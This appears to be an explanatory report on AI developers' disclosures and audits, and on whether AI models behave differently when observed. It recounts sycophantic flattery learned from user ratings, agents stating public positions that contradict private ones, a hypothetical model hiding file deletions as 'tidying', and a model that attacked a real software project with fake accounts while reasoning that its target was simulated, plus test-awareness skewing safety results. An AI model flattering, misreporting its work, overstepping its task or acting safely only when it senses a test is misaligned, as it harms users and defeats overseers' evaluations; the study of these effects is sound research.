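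The next review was harsher. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of AI automating AI research. The report relied on a survey of how staff used the company's models, which METR thought was too small and poorly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

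The survey covered 16 people. If nobody in a random sample of 16 employees held a particular view, as many as 17 per cent of all employees could still hold it. A company could publish such a survey honestly and in full, and readers without statistical training might still put too much confidence in its results.

In its second risk report, a 186-page document published in August 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, describes the resulting change to an earlier risk rating as "quiet". A company that cared only about its image would probably have left the gap out, but the disclosure was easy to miss, as were the setbacks in the Mythos 5 system card.

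### Choosing a version for the public ranking

AI companies also compete in public rankings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined one of the best known, Chatbot Arena, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Visitors to the site type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn these votes into ratings. Singh and colleagues found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

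Picking the highest of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if every vote is honest. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but luck moves each rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. A reader who sees only that rating can't tell how many others the company discarded.

The ranking's operators disputed some of the paper's claims. They said all developers were welcome to submit more models, and it wasn't unfair if some chose to submit more than others. Private testing legitimately helps a developer find out which version people prefer before releasing it. Fresh votes on the released version would also remove the effect of luck. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models in the ranking, so both sides had an interest in the dispute.

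In April 2025 Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for its Llama 4 Maverick model, enough for second place in a ranking based on users' votes. Meta's announcement mentioned that this was an experimental chat version, but the version people could download was different, and it came 32nd when the operators added it to the ranking. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters, and they then changed their rules.

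In this case an audience affected what a company built, since Meta prepared a version of Maverick that suited the voters. Openness also helped to expose the problem, because people could download Maverick and soon noticed that it didn't write like the version in the ranking.

### Testifying in the Senate

Company executives also speak to politicians on camera. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines 15 hours of recordings from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that the witnesses told stories about AI's past and future that favored certain kinds of regulation and made others seem unworkable or even anti-American.

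She compares this with the legal scholar Ari Waldman's work on earlier privacy hearings. Waldman found that in more than fifteen hearings between 2015 and 2020, technology executives consistently described privacy as giving users control over their data. He thought this definition was so narrow that companies could honestly say they cared about privacy while doing little to protect it.

Leach is a strong critic of the industry, and her study doesn't compare companies' public testimony with what they told senators in private. Executives might have made the same arguments in both settings, in which case the cameras changed nothing. Persuading senators is also a normal part of a hearing, so a polished speech isn't necessarily grandstanding.

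Unlike a system card, a hearing lets senators ask follow-up questions. But 15 hours shared among 21 witnesses comes to about 43 minutes each, including the time senators spend talking. If an executive says a model passed its safety tests, a senator who hasn't seen the results can do little to check the claim.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training and interviews with researchers. The company could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

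Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. In their main calculation, a score that combines many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

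People outside the company would have struggled to tell whether its models had started improving faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could suggest a single jump in ability followed by the old rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation much harder to believe. Asking employees would not have settled the matter either. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but this doesn't measure how quickly the company's models improve.

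Access to internal records also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

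Anthropic has promised to take extra care if AI speeds up its research dramatically. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

### The evidence readers couldn't see

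The public got METR's conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

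METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is an improvement on an ordinary company report, in which readers can't see what is missing. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

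Redaction was especially harmful here because, as METR says, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. One honest auditor can report a clear test failure, and other readers would add little. But a second group of experts might well reach a different conclusion from ambiguous evidence, and in this case nobody else had the chance to assess it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could show other laboratories how to work faster. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He also supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would give the evidence to people who, unlike METR, could demand it.

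### Auditors by the end of the year

In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX told the White House that they would each hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they also promised internal controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies will set minimum standards for these controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have independent board committees review progress by then.

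All of these pledges are voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. Only one of the commitments with dates, a roadmap for the safety controls, requires the company to announce anything to the public.

Auditors can guard against some weaknesses of public disclosure, but their value depends on terms that these deadlines don't settle. METR's experience suggests that the right to disclose redactions is among the most important. An auditor who can see internal records but can't reveal that the company has redacted the report might leave the public worse informed than no auditor would, because readers would assume that someone independent had approved the full account.

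In September, advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review advanced AI systems (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The public can't judge whether a review was thorough without knowing what the reviewers were supposed to check.

### Secrets or image

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. Publishing exactly how they prevent the theft of model weights would help thieves. Describing their training data can invite lawsuits, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one. Anthropic's redactions fit its stated fear of helping rivals fairly well. According to Mowshowitz, they included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic's progress, and a competitor would want to know which of these Anthropic had already overcome.

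The wording of the August report is harder to explain this way. A rival would learn no more from "roughly two" than from "not yet by a factor of 2". The second phrase was accurate if Anthropic trusted its central estimate, and the company may have been cautious about a number it thought was too high. But the phrase also left readers thinking the speed-up was well below a worrying level, when the private report left much more doubt.

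Image management isn't a perfect explanation either. Anthropic let METR see the private report, knowing that METR would publish its own conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive had said in September that AI's growing role in building new AI was his first concern, so evidence of a large speed-up would have supported his public argument. A company can also have several audiences, and news of faster research might alarm a regulator but please an investor.

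Ten of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed none of the key facts about their environmental impact, including energy and water use. They might have been avoiding criticism, but an energy figure also gives rivals a clue to how much computing power went into a model. A missing energy figure is therefore weaker evidence of image management than a missing water figure.

These motives could become easier to tell apart over time. A technique that would help competitors today may be common knowledge in a year, but an embarrassing fact can stay embarrassing for much longer. Auditors could require companies to set an expiry date for each redaction and publicly explain any request to extend it. If Anthropic still wanted to hide METR's evidence after its rivals had caught up, it would need a different reason from the one it gave in November.

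## Whether AI systems act for an audience

Meta chose which version of Maverick to show the voters, but a model's own output might also come to favor appearances, in two ways. If training rewards whatever observers like, pleasing habits become more common even though nobody intended them. A finished model can also detect signs of an audience and respond differently because of them.

Running the same task with and without signs of an audience can reveal whether a model responds to the audience. A model that learned to flatter in training will do so in both cases, so finding that habit requires comparing its answers with the facts.

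### How approval made ChatGPT flatter people

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and realised within days that the update had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's responses to prompts by combining several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

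Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks make up a fifth of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Over many prompts, training with the second weighting produces a model that flatters users, even if it has no notion of an audience.

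Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people give them too early. Someone who asks whether to quit a job rates the advice before acting on it. Prat warned against judging decisions before anyone knows their consequences, and these ratings do that. In its first statement about the update, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

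Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small number of users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. The standard evaluations looked good too, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

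OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It credits early usage and internal signals for the quick reversal, but Willison says the flattery had also become a big news story. The public had helped to reward flattery by rating single answers, but recognised it as a fault when people compared and discussed the answers.

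UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message also affects how sycophantic a model is. A company could therefore publish conversations whose phrasing happened to discourage flattery, and make a model look more candid than most people would find it.

### If readers of public logs did the rating

Public logs would give AI companies a new source of approval and disapproval. Readers would share the passages that shocked or amused them, and a company under pressure might train its next model not to write such things. This is a prediction, but the GPT-4o update makes it plausible.

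The hypothetical coding model that deleted files without permission in 40 of 2,000 runs might have plainly reported the deletions in 20 of those runs and written that it had "tidied the workspace" in the other 20. Suppose readers complain about the first 20, and the company trains the model until the complaints stop. The model might no longer delete files in those cases, which leaves 20 deletions, or it might now describe every deletion as tidying, which leaves all 40. In either case the public log would no longer mention deletions, and only someone who checked the files could tell which had happened.

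More generally, rewarding a model for reasoning traces that look acceptable can make the traces less informative.

Public reactions could reach a model even if its developer never decided to use them. Developers train models partly on text from the internet, which would include the published logs and people's comments on them. A later model could learn which kinds of passages people had mocked. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be.

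A developer could reduce the problem by training on checked outcomes, such as whether the files are still there, and by keeping readers' reactions out of the reward. Outsiders could verify this only if the training records were also public. Ignoring the public entirely would still be a mistake, because some complaints about a log will be correct and may concern faults the developer missed.

### Reports that overstate results

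A reader can tell much faster whether a research report looks successful than whether it is right, so training on readers' approval could easily encourage exaggeration. Suppose a company asks a model to invent a training method that matches the best human-designed one. The model's method achieves a tenth of the human one's gain, but the model writes it up as a major advance.

An AI model that exaggerates its success could be making an ordinary error. If it tries many variations and reports the best one, it will overstate its success because the best result is partly luck. Developers did much the same on Chatbot Arena, and a human researcher can make the same mistake. Other kinds of error should sometimes make a report too modest, so a long series of reports that erred only on the flattering side would be better evidence that training had favored impressive results.

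A model that exaggerates its results might not be responding to its readers. Researchers could test this by having a model write up the same experiment for a public website and for a private file, then checking both versions against the data. If both versions were equally exaggerated, the audience would not be the cause, although training that rewarded approval still might be.

### What agents wrote in public and off the record

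*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) compared public and private answers directly. Two copies of the same model played colleagues with different roles who had to make a decision together. In one scenario, academics decided whether to submit a manuscript, and the others concerned a promotion at a company and the endorsement of a bill.

Each debate lasted five rounds. At every turn, a model first answered privately, after being told that the other character would never see the answer, and then made a public statement. Only the public statements entered the shared conversation. The model had to begin both answers by choosing one of two positions, such as endorsing the bill or not, so the researchers could count how often its public and private positions differed.

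The researchers also varied the relationship between the characters. In some debates, something in their past or future gave one character something to lose by disagreeing openly with the other. For example, a coming grant application might depend on getting the manuscript published. In others, the added background encouraged the characters to stick to the views that suited their roles. A fifth of the debates had no added background. No prompt told a model to agree, persuade or win. The study ran 750 debates, covering ten models, three scenarios and five background conditions, with five repetitions of each combination.

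One character's public and private positions differed 2.8 per cent of the time without added background, and 39.9 per cent of the time when the character was under pressure to agree. The rate for the other character, which faced no such pressure, hardly changed. Results for the pressured character varied greatly between models, as the table shows.

| Model | No added background | Pressure from the past | Pressure from the future |
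|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 92% | 91% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 85% | 71% |
| GLM-5 | 5% | 83% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0% | 37% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12% | 31% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 20% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5% | 13% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 9% | 9% |

The public and private answers differed in more than the choice of position. When the researchers removed those choices and compared the remaining text, the rate of contradiction between public and private answers rose from 2 to 19 per cent. In some private answers, the characters explained why. One wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", but that the evidence for the promotion was still insufficient.

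The models changed their public answers mainly when the character had something to lose by disagreeing. The labels "public" and "off the record" appeared in every debate, so they can't by themselves explain the jump from 3 to 40 per cent. Adding background didn't cause it either, because positions differed only 0.5 per cent of the time when the background supported the character's own view.

A model can yield to the pressure and still have a low figure in the table. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's character sided with its colleague in 33 per cent of public statements when the character's future was at stake, up from 12 per cent without added background. Its private positions always matched its public ones, so a test that only compares the two would miss this kind of conformity.

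When agreement could bring future benefits, DeepSeek V3.2's character sided with its colleague in 27 per cent of private answers but 11 per cent of public ones, the opposite of what one might expect. This is a good reason not to assume that the private answer is the sincere one. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't claim that it is, and treat both answers as outputs written for different readers.

Role-play could explain most of the result. The prompts gave each model a character with a career and relationships to protect, and much of the fiction and biography that models learn from describes people who hide their doubts in such situations. A novelist writing a junior academic's diary, for example, would probably make it contradict what she told a powerful colleague that day. The result may not carry over to an AI system that writes code under its own name, because that system has no sponsor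 to please.

Role-play can still have real consequences. A company might tell its negotiating agent that a supplier is a valued partner. If the agent drops a justified objection to keep the relationship friendly, the company loses money whether the agent was performing for an audience or playing its assigned role well. But the audience in these debates was one colleague with influence over the character's future. The results are much weaker evidence about strangers reading a log, who usually have no such influence.

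### Word choice under observation

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, came closer to testing the effect of an outside audience. They ran 100 ten-round debates in which four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 discussed whether AI is conscious. They varied only a notice in the prompt about who was observing.

They measured word variety by dividing the number of different words in a text by the total number of words, so a repetitive text scores low. They then calculated how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds of a debate, and recorded the average message length.

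| What the notice told the models | Rise in word variety | Characters per message |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are under monitoring and evaluation, by unnamed observers | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is monitoring and evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

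The paper's title overstates these results. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the first and last rows differed significantly in word variety. The obvious comparison, between monitored models and models told that nobody was monitoring them, was inconclusive. The comparison between human and AI observers was also inconclusive, although the paper suggests that it matters who is watching.

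The evidence for an effect on length is firmer, but the effect is small. Messages for a university audience were about 3 per cent longer than the others. That condition most resembles a public log, since most readers of a log would be an audience rather than examiners. If GPT-5.2 reacts to such readers at all, it may do so mostly by writing slightly more.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also repeated four conditions, and for each one the averages of the two sets of debates matched to within half a percentage point. That is surprisingly close, since averages of 20 debates that vary this much would usually differ by a point or two, so a repetition by another team would be more reassuring.

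Word variety is also weak evidence about decisions. "Release the model today" and "Delay the model today" have the same score. The ratio also tends to rise as messages get shorter, because a short text has less room for repetition. The researchers point out that a higher score doesn't mean a better argument. When they read the debates, they found the same philosophical positions in every condition, with about the same sophistication.

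The form of the answers did differ. Under monitoring by university researchers, the models often used numbered points and bold headings, while those told that nobody was monitoring them wrote more flowing prose. This may just be ordinary adaptation to a reader. A doctor writes differently to a patient than to a colleague, and few people would call that performance if both letters contain the same diagnosis. A change in form becomes a problem if it makes errors harder to see, as the planned format did for GPT-5's solutions in the experiment by Lim and colleagues.

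### Models that recognise a test

Changes in an AI system's behaviour matter more than changes in its vocabulary. Some evidence about behaviour comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left it connected to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

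Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, replayed the situation with a simulated internet. Before the attack, they edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either asked the model about the maintainer or let it continue. When asked, with about four pieces of evidence added, it usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was not allowed. When left to continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

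Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. A member of the public who read only those answers would badly misjudge how the models act. But this gap between answers and actions can arise without the models performing for an audience. Answering a question is very different from working through a long hacking task, and the researchers suggest that safety training may carry over better to answering questions. The size of the gap also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

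The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, was the newest Anthropic model in the comparison and didn't attack. It wrote more often in its reasoning trace that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended. Models that write this generally don't attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness of testing may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from this awareness, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

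The distinction matters to anyone who relies on the results. Suppose an older model mentions that it may be in a test in 10 per cent of runs, and a newer one in 60 per cent. Each model never attacks in those runs but attacks in half of the others. The newer model looks far safer because its attack rate is 20 per cent and the older model's is 45 per cent, but the two would be equally dangerous in work that doesn't resemble a test.

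Looking only at runs in which the model makes no such remark may not correct for this, because a model can treat a situation as a test without writing so. Anthropic examined the internal activity of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found signs of this in about 29 per cent of behavioral test transcripts, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that models could tell tests from real use when asked, though some remarked on it unprompted more than others.

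Anthropic now reports how often its tools link a model's recognition that it is being tested to a choice the model makes. The tools made this link in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how these choices changed. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the model behaved a little more politely or refrained from something dangerous. The transcripts come from artificial audits, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

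Recognising an artificial setting doesn't always make a model more careful. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was part of a simulation and used this to justify the attack. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Models usually show restraint when they remark that someone is testing their conduct, but they can use the idea that nothing in the setting is real as an excuse.

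Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The pattern fits what the researchers call motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue its task. Such reasoning could easily mislead someone reading a public log, but there is no evidence that the model wrote it for readers. Training that rewards finished tasks might produce the same arguments.

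OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also shows that a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replays because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. In separate simulations in September 2026, UK AISI found that the model attempted such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

If models are more careful when they recognise a test of their conduct, constant public logging might keep them careful by leading them to treat all their work as open to inspection. This would be an AI version of the discipline effect. Anthropic wants Claude to behave consistently whether or not anyone is testing it, and a permanent audience might make that easier. But this assumes that a model would respond to public readers as it does to safety testers. It might also make its log look better, or become careless when it worked without logs.

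### What a test with a real audience would need

Nobody has yet shown that publishing an AI system's logs makes the system perform for the public. In the experiments, models reacted to an influential colleague, a notice about researchers or signs of a safety test. The public is a larger and more varied audience than those in the experiments, and most readers will never respond to what they read.

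A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give a coding model thousands of identical tasks and tell it in half of them that strangers will read the log online. They should then count deleted files and broken programs and check whether the log records them, rather than measure the log's style. If the model deletes files without permission in 2 per cent of private runs, the researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 1 per cent in public runs. No court could offer anywhere near that many cases for an experiment, but a developer could complete the runs in a short time.

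The notice might make the results hard to interpret, because a model could treat a sentence about strangers as a hint to be careful. A third group of runs, with a prompt that asks for care but doesn't mention readers, would help separate the two effects. If this group improved as much as the group given the notice, the instruction to be careful would be enough to explain the change.

A truly private setting for comparison could be harder to find. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name, a human operator's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research. So the model could still find signs of an audience without the sentence about readers.

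Even a perfect version of this experiment would test only how a finished model responds. To learn whether public reactions had changed the model through training, researchers would need to compare two models that differed only in whether those reactions influenced the reward. Developers can train such pairs, but outsiders would need to know exactly what went into each model to make the comparison.
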